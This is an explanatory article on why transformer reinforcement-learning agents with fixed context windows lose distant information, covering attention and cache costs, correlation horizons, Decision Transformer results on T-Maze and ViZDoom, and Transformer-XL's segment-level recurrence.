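# Why transformer agents with fixed context windows lose distant information, and the architectures that remember longer

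## How a transformer agent uses its past, and what a longer past costs

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation (a camera image, a few numbers, a screen of text), takes an action, and may receive a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has received into its next action, and its history is the record of everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. A robot crossing a building and a language model that fixes a bug by typing commands are both agents.

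Many recent policies are transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer agent takes in a stretch of its history as a sequence of tokens, the units a transformer processes, and predicts the next action from them. The maximum length of this stretch is called the context window. Anything older is dropped, even if the agent still needs it, which is known as truncation. Designers accept this loss because a longer window takes more computation.

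### Why the whole history can matter

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it moves, and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction to its sensors, so its current observation is not enough to determine where it is. This condition, in which the current observation lacks something the agent needs, is called partial observability. A robot that acted only on its latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

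Their smallest example shows how the past makes up for this. Four squares lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent can move east or west. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares, so a step east and a step west have the same chance of reaching the goal. Suppose it moves east twice and finds no goal either time. The probabilities that it is on squares one, two and four start at a third each, become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 after the first move, and 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74 after the second. A step west now reaches the goal with a probability of about 68%, and a step east with about 22%. Because the three squares look the same, the agent can only work out that west is better if it remembers moving east twice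 without finding the goal.

Kaelbling and colleagues call such a running set of probabilities a belief state. A correctly computed belief state can replace the history, because no further detail about the past would improve the agent's decisions. But computing it requires a model of how the environment behaves and a probability for every state the world could be in. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) point out in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* that the best policy is in general a function of either the complete history, which scales badly with time, or the belief state, which scales badly with the number of states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of such problems.) A transformer agent usually has no model of its environment and works from the history.

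A given task may not need a long history. van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier in which policies that used only the current observation came within 20% of the best possible value on 60% of the problems. The history a task needs depends on how far back the useful information lies, and Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) give a way to measure this in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*. They write the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_{1:t})$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_{1:t}$, which contains the observations up to step $t$ and the actions before it. For any task, they find the smallest number of recent steps that predicts the next reward as well as the full history does, and the smallest number that does the same for the next observation. The larger of the two is an upper bound on how many steps of history are needed by the optimal policy that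 looks back least. When the observation reveals the full state, the bound is one step.

The bound can be loose. In a task called Repeat First, the agent must keep repeating its first observation, so the reward depends on an event up to 831 steps old. Yet Ni and colleagues estimate that an optimal policy needs only the last two steps. This is probably because an agent that answered correctly on the previous step can copy that answer. Most long-memory tasks in their survey have no such shortcut.

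Without a shortcut, truncation sets a hard limit on performance. A policy with a window of $k$ steps gives the same action probabilities after any two histories whose last $k$ steps agree. If two such histories are equally likely, and one calls for a left turn and the other for a right turn, a policy that turns left with probability $p$ is correct with probability $p$ in the first case and $1-p$ in the second. Its average accuracy is one half for any $p$, so more training cannot raise it.

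### One attention head

Inside the window a transformer relates tokens to each other through self-attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of a whole architecture. Each token is a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies the vector $x_t$ of token $t$ by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value the content it passes on if there is a match. For token $t$ the output of the head is

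$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\exp\left(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp\left(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}\;v_i$$

The dot product $q_t^\top k_i$ is large when the query of token $t$ matches the key of token $i$. The softmax (the exponentials and the division by their sum) turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. If an agent at a fork in the road needs the colour of a sign it passed earlier, the head can learn a query that matches the sign's key, so that the sign's value dominates the average. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in the key, keeps them in a usable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the large scores from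 long keys push the softmax into regions where its gradients are very small.

Both sums stop at $t$, so each token uses only itself and earlier tokens. In training, the model computes all positions at once, so a causal mask excludes later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them zero weight. One pass over a recorded episode therefore yields a prediction at every step without using later tokens. Real models run several attention heads in parallel in each layer and stack multiple layers.

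Attention connects any two tokens in the window directly, however far apart they are. A recurrent network, which updates a single hidden state step by step, has to carry a fact through every intermediate update. Ni and colleagues found that transformer agents could use an observation from 1,500 steps earlier when they had the history in context. Agents lose old information because their windows are kept short to save compute and memory, not because attention fades over such distances.

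### What is quadratic and what is not

Training on a sequence of $n$ tokens means comparing $n$ queries with $n$ keys, about $n^2$ pairs for each head in each layer. The causal mask makes nearly half of these pairs irrelevant, but doubling the length still quadruples their number. Each comparison multiplies vectors, so Vaswani and colleagues give the complexity of a layer as order $n^2 d$, where $d$ is the width of the token vectors, compared with $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. Attention took less computation for the sentences they translated, which were mostly shorter than $d$. In agents, $n$ is often larger than $d$, because the network is narrow and the episode is very long.

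There is some evidence that no algorithm will avoid attention's quadratic running time. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves quadratic lower bounds assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely used conjecture concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Roughly, it holds that once the clauses are long enough, no algorithm does much better than trying every combination. The proofs connect attention to problems such as Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of finding a pair of vectors whose dot product is zero. If the hypothesis is true, this takes close to $n^2$ steps, about as many as comparing every vector with every other. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derives further bounds of this kind for approximate attention, under a version of the hypothesis that also covers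 randomised algorithms. These bounds apply to worst-case inputs, and an agent's history may be far from the worst case. The 2022 paper also shows that linear time is enough if a polynomial replaces the exponential in the score, but this changes the function being computed, and the model may lose accuracy.

An agent acts by producing one token after another, and the simplest program would run the whole sequence through the network again for each new token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, points out that attention would then take on the order of $n^2$ operations per token and $n^3$ for the episode. In practice, programs store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. This works because the causal mask prevents a new token from altering earlier keys and values. For each new token, the model computes one query, compares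 it with the stored keys, and appends one new key and value. This takes on the order of $n$ operations per token and $n^2$ for the episode.

In exchange, the agent has to hold the cache in memory, and the cache grows with every token. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) describes ordinary caching as linear growth in memory and quadratic growth in computation, which is correct if the computation is totaled over the whole sequence.

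| | Attention work per new token | Attention work over $n$ tokens | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, one pass | – | order $n^2$ | none |
| Acting, no cache | order $n^2$ | order $n^3$ | none |
| Acting, with cache | order $n$ | order $n^2$ | grows with $n$ |
| Acting, with cache and a window of $w$ tokens | order $w$ | order $nw$ | stops growing at $w$ |

The cache takes up $2NLD\rho$ bytes for $N$ layers, $L$ tokens, width $D$ and $\rho$ bytes per number, where the 2 stands for keys and values (Tirmazi, 2026, *Context Compaction for World Models*). Tirmazi's own model, which predicts the rooms of a small video game, has 8 layers, a width of 384 and four-byte numbers. It uses nine tokens per step, so a window of 128 steps takes 28.3 MB. Large language models need far more. *How To Scale Your Model* gives 6.7 GB for LLaMA 2-13B on a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, so the caches for four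 such sequences take up more memory than the model's 26 GB of weights. Sebastian Raschka calculates that the newer Qwen3 8B adds 144 KiB per token, or 4.5 GiB for 32,768 tokens. At that rate, a window of a million tokens, which some language models now offer, would take about 137 GiB.

A large cache also slows the agent down, because the processor has to read all of it for every new token while doing very little arithmetic on each number. How To Scale Your Model therefore treats attention during generation as limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the chip. Designers can reduce the memory each token takes up. Qwen3 8B shares keys and values among several heads. One design that Tirmazi tested shares them across its upper layers and restricts its lower layers to a short window, which fits 1,020 steps into the 28.3 MB that otherwise hold 128. However, that model lost most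 of its ability to retrieve old rooms once it had to work from its own generated frames. The cache also still grows linearly with the history, though more slowly.

### An episode of 9,600 steps

The longest test in *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023) is a 9,600-step episode in a T-shaped maze, where a cue at the start shows which way the agent should turn at the end. Each step takes three tokens, one each for the observation, the action, and the return-to-go (the total reward still to come). The episode is therefore 28,800 tokens long, and one training pass over all of it would compare 28,800², or about 829 million, pairs of tokens per head and layer. Storing a four-byte weight for each pair would take 3.3 GB for one head in one layer. Modern implementations avoid storing the weights but still have to compute them.

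If the episode is cut into consecutive segments of 30 steps, or 90 tokens, which the model processes one at a time, there are 320 segments, and each needs 90² = 8,100 comparisons. The total is about 2.6 million, smaller than for the whole episode at once by a factor of 320, the number of segments. A window of 90 tokens that slides along the episode needs the same number of comparisons, 28,800 × 90. But with segments, no token attends to any token in another segment. The cue is in segment 1 and the turn is in segment 320, so the comparison that would have linked them is among the 827 million that segmenting removes.

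The factor of 320 refers to the number of pairs, and running times follow it only loosely. RATE, the agent that Cherepanov and colleagues propose in this paper, trains on three segments and passes a small memory from each to the next. They compared it with a Decision Transformer, which processes its whole window at once. In the maze, RATE needed 16 seconds per training epoch against 96, and 3,148 MiB of graphics memory against 8,608. In Minigrid-Memory, a grid world with much the same structure, memory use was almost equal (4,102 MiB against 4,298) and RATE was slower, at 34 seconds against 17. Windows there were only 90 steps long, so the pairs probably don't account for most of the time or memory, and RATE has to process its segments in order.

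The maze agents were small, with eight layers and a width of 64. By Tirmazi's formula, a cache for all 28,800 tokens would take about 118 MB at four bytes per number, which any current graphics card can hold. So for a small agent in a simulated maze, the main burden of a long window is in training. For a large language model that serves many users at once, the size of the cache becomes a problem much sooner.

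### Context length and correlation horizon

Whether a window is long enough depends on the task, and papers on agent memory have often been vague about this. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, propose two numbers. The context length $K$ is the largest number of past steps that the agent can process at once. It counts steps, each consisting of an observation, an action and a reward, so a Decision Transformer with $K = 30$ has a window of 90 tokens. (For language models the usual unit is the token.) The correlation horizon $\xi$ is the delay between an informative event and the decision that depends on it:

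$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$$

where the event begins at step $t_e$ and lasts for $\Delta t$ further steps, and the agent needs the information at step $t_r$. In the game ViZDoom-Two-Colors, a coloured pillar stands in view until step 45, and the agent must then go on collecting objects of that colour. At step 46 the horizon is 46 − 0 − 45 + 1 = 2. An episode runs for up to 2,100 steps, and at the last one, step 2,099, the horizon is 2,055.

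A task requires short-term memory when $\xi \le K$ and long-term memory when $\xi > K$. The terms come from psychology, but here they don't refer to clock time. A horizon of 22 steps is a short-term problem for an agent with $K = 22$ but a long-term one for an agent with $K = 14$.

Most benchmarks contain a whole range of horizons, as the estimates by Cherepanov and colleagues show:

| Task | What the agent has to recall | Correlation horizons (steps) |
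|---|---|---|
| Minigrid-Memory, corridor of fixed length $L$ | an object in a room at the start | $L + 1$ |
| POPGym Autoencode, hard version | earlier observations, which it must reproduce | 2 to 312 |
| Memory Maze, 9×9 | the layout and the places of coloured objects | 28 to 1,000 |
| Memory Maze, 15×15 | the same, in a larger maze | 45 to 4,000 |
| ViZDoom-Two-Colors | the colour of a pillar that has disappeared | 2 to 2,055 |

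A wide range of horizons makes scores hard to interpret, because an agent can do well on the short ones alone. Cherepanov and colleagues demonstrated this with SAC-GPT-2, an agent that combines a standard learning algorithm with a GPT-2-style transformer. In Minigrid-Memory with corridors of varying length, and so with horizons from 7 to 22, it had a high success rate with context windows of both $K = 22$ and $K = 14$. When the corridor length was fixed so that every horizon was 22, the agent with $K = 14$ failed, so its earlier success was not evidence of long-term memory. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend testing long-term memory only with windows shorter than the shortest horizon in the task. Two other transformer agents, DTQN and DQN-GPT-2, performed well across three tasks while the horizon $\xi$ stayed within $K$, but their performance dropped sharply beyond it.

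An agent can still fail when the event is inside its window. Ni and colleagues separate memory, the recall of a past event, from credit assignment, working out which past action earned a present reward. In their experiments, transformers improved memory but not credit assignment, and they needed a lot of data even on tasks with short dependencies. Cherepanov and colleagues deliberately treat the two as one because both link events across time. This makes horizons easier to measure, but it means that an agent can fail with $\xi \le K$ for reasons unrelated to memory.

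Short-term memory requires only a context window at least as long as the horizon, because attention can reach every step in the window. A longer window increases training time and cache size. Long-term memory requires another component that carries information past the edge of the window. Cherepanov and colleagues call this component a memory mechanism, which turns the context length $K$ into a larger effective context $K_{\text{eff}}$. The oldest example is the hidden state of a recurrent network, which takes in one step at a time ($K = 1$) but can still act on much earlier steps. Another is a transformer that passes a memory between segments. With three segments of 30 steps, RATE has an effective context of 90 steps in training, though its attention never spans more than one segment.

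A memory mechanism has a harder task than attention. Attention can search the stored tokens when the agent makes a decision, at which point the information it needs is already known. A memory mechanism must choose what to keep while the event is still in the window, possibly thousands of steps before anything shows that the event mattered, and then preserve that information through every update in between.

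## A Decision Transformer in a maze that needs one remembered bit

The Decision Transformer has no memory mechanism, so it shows the effect of truncation alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Decision Transformer* (2021) for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without trying out actions. They trained a GPT-style transformer to predict the next action in the recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word, whereas many other offline methods estimate how much future reward each action will bring.

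### Three tokens per step

The return-to-go, one of the three tokens for each step alongside the observation and the action, adds up the rewards from step $t$ to the final step $T$:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The return-to-go is easy to compute for a recorded episode because the recording already contains the later rewards. If the only reward is a 1 at the very end, the return-to-go is 1 at every step of a successful episode and 0 at every step of a failed one. From these recordings, the transformer learns which actions go with which outcomes. When the trained agent runs, the user sets the first return-to-go to the desired return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. Starting with a return-to-go of 1 should produce the behaviour found in the successful recordings.

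The network adds a learned timestep vector to all three tokens of a step, then applies causal self-attention. It predicts the action from the output at the observation token. Training reduces the error between predicted and recorded actions, averaged over all steps.

This procedure truncates the history both in training, which uses pieces of $K$ steps sampled from the recorded episodes, and in action, which keeps only the last $K$ steps before each new prediction. Chen and colleagues used $K = 50$ for the Atari game Pong and $K = 30$ for three other Atari games. That was enough for these games, and some past clearly helped, since the Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 with $K = 1$, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Each observation already contained several stacked frames, so the gain may have little to do with remembering events. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer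 context helps the network work out which of the many policies in the data it is imitating. For Key-to-Door, a task in which an early action decides a late reward, they put the whole episode in context instead of using a fixed window.

### Following the cue out of the window

Ni and colleagues adapted the T-Maze, a task from neuroscience, into the Passive T-Maze, which tests only memory. The agent receives its cue at one end of a corridor and has to turn at a junction at the other end.

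*Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the cue is a colour, the corridor has three grey cells, and the junction is blue. The agent has a window of four observations.

| Step | New observation | Contents of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green cue | green |
| 2 | grey | green, grey |
| 3 | grey | green, grey, grey |
| 4 | grey | green, grey, grey, grey |
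| 5 | blue junction | grey, grey, grey, blue |

When the agent reaches the junction, the new observation pushes the cue for which way to turn out of the context window. A window of five would be long enough for this maze, but not for one with a corridor one cell longer. The agent needs only two observations, the cue and the junction. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose an agent that learns which observation to discard, and for such an agent two slots are enough for a corridor of any length.

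A Decision Transformer's window also holds actions and returns-to-go, so the cue might survive there. In the version of the maze that Cherepanov and colleagues used for the RATE paper, each observation consists of four numbers: the agent's vertical position; the cue, which is 1 or −1 at the first step and 0 from then on; a flag that turns to 1 just before the junction; and random noise. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the correct turn and nothing otherwise, so in successful episodes the return-to-go is 1 all the way, whichever turn is right. The recorded actions come from a scripted player that knows the cue, but an episode can last only two steps longer than the corridor, so the player can do little except walk straight to the junction.

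Once the cue has left the window, an episode that calls for "up" and one that calls for "down" give the model the same input, apart from noise unrelated to the cue. Average success therefore cannot exceed one half. The network's weights can't supply the missing cue, because they store what is common to the training episodes, such as the rule that a cue of 1 means "up", while the environment draws the cue afresh for each episode.

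### What short training pieces leave out

Truncation during training causes a different problem. With episodes of 480 steps and a window of 90, the program picks a random starting point between 0 and 390 and trains on the 90 steps from there. Only the piece that starts at 0 contains the cue and only the piece that starts at 390 contains the turn, so no piece contains both.

In the piece with the cue, the correct action is to keep walking, so the cue predicts nothing. In the piece with the turn, half of the recorded episodes go up and half go down. If the network gives "up" the probability $p$, its average loss on that step is

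$$-\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = \tfrac12$, where it equals $\ln 2$, about 0.69. No change to the attention weights can push it lower on average, so nothing in training encourages the network to store the cue or look for it.

The two effects need separate remedies. If a designer trains on 90-step pieces and then gives the finished agent a window of 480, attention can reach the cue, but the network has never learned to use it. If the designer instead trains on whole episodes and shortens the window afterwards, the network has learned the rule but lacks the fact it needs. An agent with a memory mechanism can also have the training problem, because it doesn't learn to carry information from a cue to a decision if training never requires it. Waide and Lieck (2026) point out in *Decision Titan* that randomly sampled pieces miss long-range dependencies, and they train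 their memory agent on entire episodes, processed in consecutive chunks.

Some experiments in the RATE paper have this problem. For Memory Maze, Cherepanov and colleagues cut 1,000-step episodes into 90-step pieces. An object's location in that maze can matter hundreds of steps later, but none of the agents were trained on a dependence longer than 90 steps.

Long episodes also make the turn a rare event. A 900-step episode has one turn and hundreds of steps along the corridor, and the loss averages over all of them. Cherepanov and colleagues tried a curriculum that progressed from short corridors to longer ones, but it did not improve results significantly.

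### The same agent with the cue supplied

The T-Maze experiment avoided the training problem. Every training episode started at the first step, so the cue was always included, and the recordings contained only successful episodes. Any drop in success on longer episodes therefore reflects information the agent lacked when it acted. Each model was trained four times, and each was tested on 100 episodes.

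OracleDT, an informed version of the agent, is a Decision Transformer with one extra vector at the beginning and end of its context. This vector encodes the bit the agent needs, which is the direction of the turn in the T-Maze or the colour of the pillar in ViZDoom-Two-Colors. A real agent would not have this information, so OracleDT's score serves as an estimate of the best achievable score.

| Test | Decision Transformer | OracleDT |
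|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 90 steps (success rate) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| T-Maze, 480 steps | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| T-Maze, 900 steps | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ViZDoom-Two-Colors (total reward) | 24.8 | 56.5 |
| – episodes with a red pillar | 7.2 | 55.3 |
| – episodes with a green pillar | 42.3 | 57.2 |

The Decision Transformer scores perfectly at 90 steps, so it has learned the rule, but at 480 steps it does no better than chance. Long episodes could cause other problems, such as timesteps that never came up in training, but OracleDT faces the same corridor and still scores 1.00, so the one bit accounts for the whole gap. When trained on episodes of up to 900 steps, the Decision Transformer matched the best model on episodes of that length and fell to about 50% only on longer ones. RATE scored 0.90 at both 480 and 900 steps in the comparison above.

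The score is exactly 0.50 because the network, even with balanced training data, ends up with a slight preference for one of the two turns. Once the cue is out of reach, it makes that turn every time and is right in half of the episodes. Cherepanov and colleagues checked this by building a small environment, Action Associative Retrieval, in which the agent must choose between two actions according to something it received at the start. They trained ten Decision Transformers on 90-step episodes and, during training, tracked the probability of choosing the first action when it was correct and the probability of choosing the second when that was correct. The two probabilities rose together on episodes of the training length, with a correlation of 1.00, but on 180-step episodes their correlation was −0.97. If an agent can't tell the two cases apart, its two probabilities add up to one, so any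 gain on one kind of episode is a loss on the other. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore take a sum above one as the sign that an agent has memory.

More recent agents pass the T-Maze easily. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), every memory in the comparison reached 1.000 on every seed, and removing an agent's memory lowered its score by 0.486, close to the 0.5 drop expected from guessing. Passing the maze is now a minimum requirement, and a narrow one, since the agent has to remember only one bit. Waide and Lieck note that the maze cannot test whether an agent remembers the order of events.

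### Red pillars and green pillars

ViZDoom-Two-Colors is a harder and messier test. The agent starts with 100 health points in a room full of acid and loses 10/32 of a point per step. It has to remember whether a pillar, visible for only 45 steps, was red or green, while objects of both colours keep appearing. An object of the pillar's colour gives the agent a reward of 1 and 25 health points, enough for about 80 more steps. An object of the other colour takes away a similar amount of health. Each step survived adds 0.02 to the reward.

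The training data came from an agent for which the pillar never disappeared. In the basic setup, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes of 90 steps, each starting with the pillar in view, and gave the Decision Transformer a 90-step window.

An agent that touched no objects would live for 320 steps and collect 6.4 points. The Decision Transformer scored barely more than that on red episodes, 7.2, but 42.3 on green ones. The average of 24.8 is far from both scores. An agent that had settled on collecting green objects would produce much the same pattern. Cherepanov and colleagues mention a bias in the training data, which may be why green became the default. They also found that in red episodes the return dropped by nearly half between the first 90 steps and the next 90, when the last images of the pillar leave the window. They report the difference between the red and green scores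 next to the average, which is sensible in any task where a fixed habit can earn a good score in half of the episodes.

The T-Maze gives no such in-between results because nothing in the corridor repeats the cue. In ViZDoom, the agent can infer the colour from its recent behaviour. If the last few objects it picked up were red, red was probably the right colour. Cherepanov and colleagues consider this strategy unstable because the recorded agent sometimes picked up the wrong colour. One such mistake in the window can lead the agent to collect the wrong objects from then on. The return-to-go may also reveal the colour if the program updates it in the usual way, because it falls by an extra point after each correct object.

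### How short the window has to be

These leaks make it hard to say what a good score proves. In their paper on evaluating memory, Cherepanov and colleagues answer with a threshold they call the context memory border. They list every pair of an informative event and a later decision in the task, work out the correlation horizon $\xi_n$ of each pair, and take the shortest:

$$\overline K=\min_n \xi_n-1$$

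The task tests only long-term memory if the window is no longer than $\overline K$, and only short-term memory if the window is at least as long as the longest horizon. For window lengths in between, the score mixes the two. A fair test of a memory mechanism also has to keep the horizon within the effective context the mechanism is supposed to provide.

The Passive T-Maze has only one such pair, and its horizon is the length of the episode. The border is therefore one step less than the episode length, and no window falls in the mixed range. In ViZDoom-Two-Colors the shortest horizon is 2, so the border is one step and any transformer with a useful window falls in the mixed range. In the 9×9 Memory Maze the border is 27 steps. The RATE paper used segments of 30 steps for its memory models and a window of 90 for the Decision Transformer, both above the border, so its Memory Maze scores are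 not clean evidence of long-term memory either.

The Minigrid-Memory experiment with SAC-GPT-2 shows how a test of long-term memory can mislead when the window exceeds the border. The horizons ranged from 7 to 22, which puts the border at 6, so a window of 14 falls in the mixed range, where the cue stays in the window in some episodes but not others. If the corridor lengths were evenly spread, the cue would still be in the window in about half of the episodes. An agent with no long-term memory could guess in the other half and succeed about 75% of the time overall. The agent could therefore look capable in mazes of varying length and then fail when Cherepanov and colleagues fixed every horizon at 22.

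Testing agents only on the maze lengths they were trained on can make the one with worse memory look better. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on T-Mazes of various lengths. With training episodes of 300 steps, the Decision Transformer scored 1.00 and the LSTM 0.87. With 600 or 900 steps, the LSTM's score collapsed, while the Decision Transformer still did well. But after training on short mazes, the LSTM still turned correctly in much longer ones, and the Decision Transformer did not. The Decision Transformer was easier to train on long sequences, but only the LSTM had long-term memory.

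### Recalling an event and learning that it mattered

The Decision Transformer learns the T-Maze from a player that always turns correctly, so it never has to discover by trial and error what the cue is for. Agents that learn by trial and error face a second problem, credit assignment, which Ni and colleagues measure by the number of future steps needed before the best action starts to earn more reward than the alternatives. In their Passive T-Maze, the memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is 1 because the agent immediately receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule on its way to the junction.

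The Active T-Maze moves the cue one cell to the left of the starting point. The agent must first step away from the junction to see the cue, and this detour helps only at the final turn. Credit assignment therefore spans the whole episode, as memory already did.

Ni and colleagues gave their agents the full episode as context in both mazes. In the passive maze, LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, while transformers still succeeded at 1,500. In the active maze, transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, but both failed at 250. Extra layers helped the transformers up to about 100 steps but no further. The transformers still reached the junction, and they had remembered the cue for far longer in the passive maze, so Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment.

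The gap between the two mazes has persisted. *MATE* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 agent earned optimal returns in the passive maze at every length tested but lower returns in the active one. The paper's own memory design, which adds up learned vectors for all past transitions, did well in both, so the active maze can be learned by trial and error.

Offline training can also get around the difficulty, provided that the whole episode fits in the window. In Key-to-Door, an agent gets its reward at a door in the third room only if it picked up a key in the first. Trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues succeeded 94.6% of the time, against 13.3% for conservative Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of actions. Much of this success comes from the return-to-go, which labels each recorded episode with its outcome from the first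 step. Imitating the successful episodes worked equally well, at 95.1%.

A transformer can fail to use a cue even when the cue is still in its context window. Ni and colleagues also tested Passive Visual Match, in which an agent sees a colour, collects apples and then has to choose the door of the same colour. Their transformers had the entire episode in context, yet on long episodes they chose the right door only about a third of the time, close to chance. They did collect many more apples than the LSTM agents. Apples provided most of the reward, and the share that depended on remembering the colour shrank as episodes got longer.

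## Transformer-XL and GTrXL: reusing stored activations from earlier segments

When a token leaves a Decision Transformer's window, everything the network computed from it goes too. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, proposed keeping some of those results. Their network, designed for language modelling, reads a long text in consecutive segments. It stores the hidden states of each segment, which are the vectors that each layer produces for the tokens, and the next segment can attend to them. Dai and colleagues call this segment-level recurrence. For layer $n$ and segment $\tau+1$, it looks like this:

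$$\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}=\left[\mathrm{SG}\!\left(h_{\tau}^{\,n-1}\right)\circ h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}\right]$$

$$q=h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}W_q^\top,\qquad k=\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}W_k^\top,\qquad v=\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}W_v^\top$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that the two sequences are joined end to end, and SG ("stop-gradient") affects only training. Queries come only from the current segment, but keys and values come from both, so a token at the start of one segment can attend to the whole previous segment.

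The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) treats reusing stored activations as a separate idea from sparse attention, which saves work by skipping pairs of tokens. Transformer-XL still compares every query with every key, and the stored activations add more keys. In the 9,600-step T-Maze, a 90-token segment would need 90 × 180 = 16,200 comparisons instead of 8,100. The whole episode would need about 5.2 million, 160 times fewer than if it were processed as a single segment.

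### How far a cue can travel

Layer $n$ reads the stored states of layer $n-1$, so information moves up one layer each time it crosses a segment boundary. Suppose a three-layer network uses four-token segments and stores one segment. The cue is the first token of segment 1.

| Segment | Lowest layer whose output can contain the cue | Where that layer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the input itself | – |
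| 2 | layer 1 | stored input from segment 1 |
| 3 | layer 2 | stored layer-1 states from segment 2 |
| 4 | layer 3 | stored layer-2 states from segment 3 |
| 5 | none | there is no layer 4 to read the layer-3 states |

The cue can influence a decision in segment 4 but not one in segment 5. The model can look back roughly as many tokens as the number of layers times the length of the stored memory, here 3 × 4 = 12 tokens. An eight-layer agent that stored one 90-token segment would reach back 720 tokens, or 240 steps, so in a 480-step T-Maze the cue could not influence the turn. Storing more segments extends the reach in proportion, and Dai and colleagues did this at test time.

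Even within this reach, the cue survives only if each layer along the way copies it. Transformer-XL stores every hidden state for a fixed time and then deletes it, whether or not it contains the cue. Cherepanov and colleagues call this static recurrence because nothing controls what the network retains or overwrites. In ViZDoom-Two-Colors, their Transformer-XL baseline scored below RATE.

The scheme worked well for text. Dai and colleagues estimated that about 900 words of context improved Transformer-XL's predictions on the hardest tenth of the examples, compared with 400 for an LSTM. Removing the recurrence from a slightly smaller model cut its useful context from 700 words to 300. Some of the benefit didn't come from long memory. Recurrence also lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 27.1 to 25.2 on a dataset of shuffled sentences, where distant text cannot help, because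 it gave the first tokens of each segment some context.

### Why positions have to be relative

Attention by itself ignores order, so the original transformer adds a position vector to each token. This fails if every segment starts counting from zero. The blog post *Transformer-XL* (Yang and Le, 2019) gives the example of two four-token segments, whose combined positions would be 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, so the network could not tell whether a token came from the old segment or the new one.

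Transformer-XL instead puts the distance between two tokens into their attention score. For a query token $i$ and a key token $j$ with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the score is

$$A_{ij}=x_i^\top W_q^\top W_{k,E}\,x_j+x_i^\top W_q^\top W_{k,R}\,R_{i-j}+u^\top W_{k,E}\,x_j+v^\top W_{k,R}\,R_{i-j}$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a vector that encodes the distance. The first term matches the content of the two tokens. The second allows the query's content to favour certain distances. The last two use learned vectors $u$ and $v$ that are the same for every query, so they express a general preference for some content and some distances.

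The distance vectors are sine and cosine waves with no learned parameters, which helps the network handle distances that did not occur in training. One model trained on 128-token segments used an attention length of 640 tokens at test time.

### Detached memory and its price

Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes predictions, and a backward pass (backpropagation), which computes how a small change to each weight would change the loss. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the program has to keep them in memory. Backpropagation through time extends the backward pass across segments. In the 9,600-step maze, it would carry the error at the turn back through all 320 segments to the cue, so the program would have to keep the intermediate results of all 320 in memory.

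Transformer-XL detaches the stored states with a stop-gradient, which treats them as constants, so the backward pass ends at the segment boundary.

| | Intermediate results held in training | What the loss can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Detached memory | one segment, plus the stored states | how the network reads its memory |
| Backpropagation through $S$ segments | $S$ segments | how it reads its memory, and what it wrote there up to $S-1$ segments ago |

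The stored states take up little space, about 1 MB with four layers, a width of 256, a memory of 256 tokens and four-byte numbers.

Detaching the stored states restricts what the network can learn. The loss can still adjust how the network reads them, because the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ act on them after the stop-gradient. If the T-Maze's turn comes one segment after the cue, this is enough, because the cue's own input vector is in the store. If the turn comes two segments after the cue, the network has to copy the cue into its hidden states during the segment in between. That segment's loss doesn't train it to do so, since the correct action there is to keep walking, and gradients from the loss at the turn don't reach that segment. The network would therefore copy the cue only by luck.

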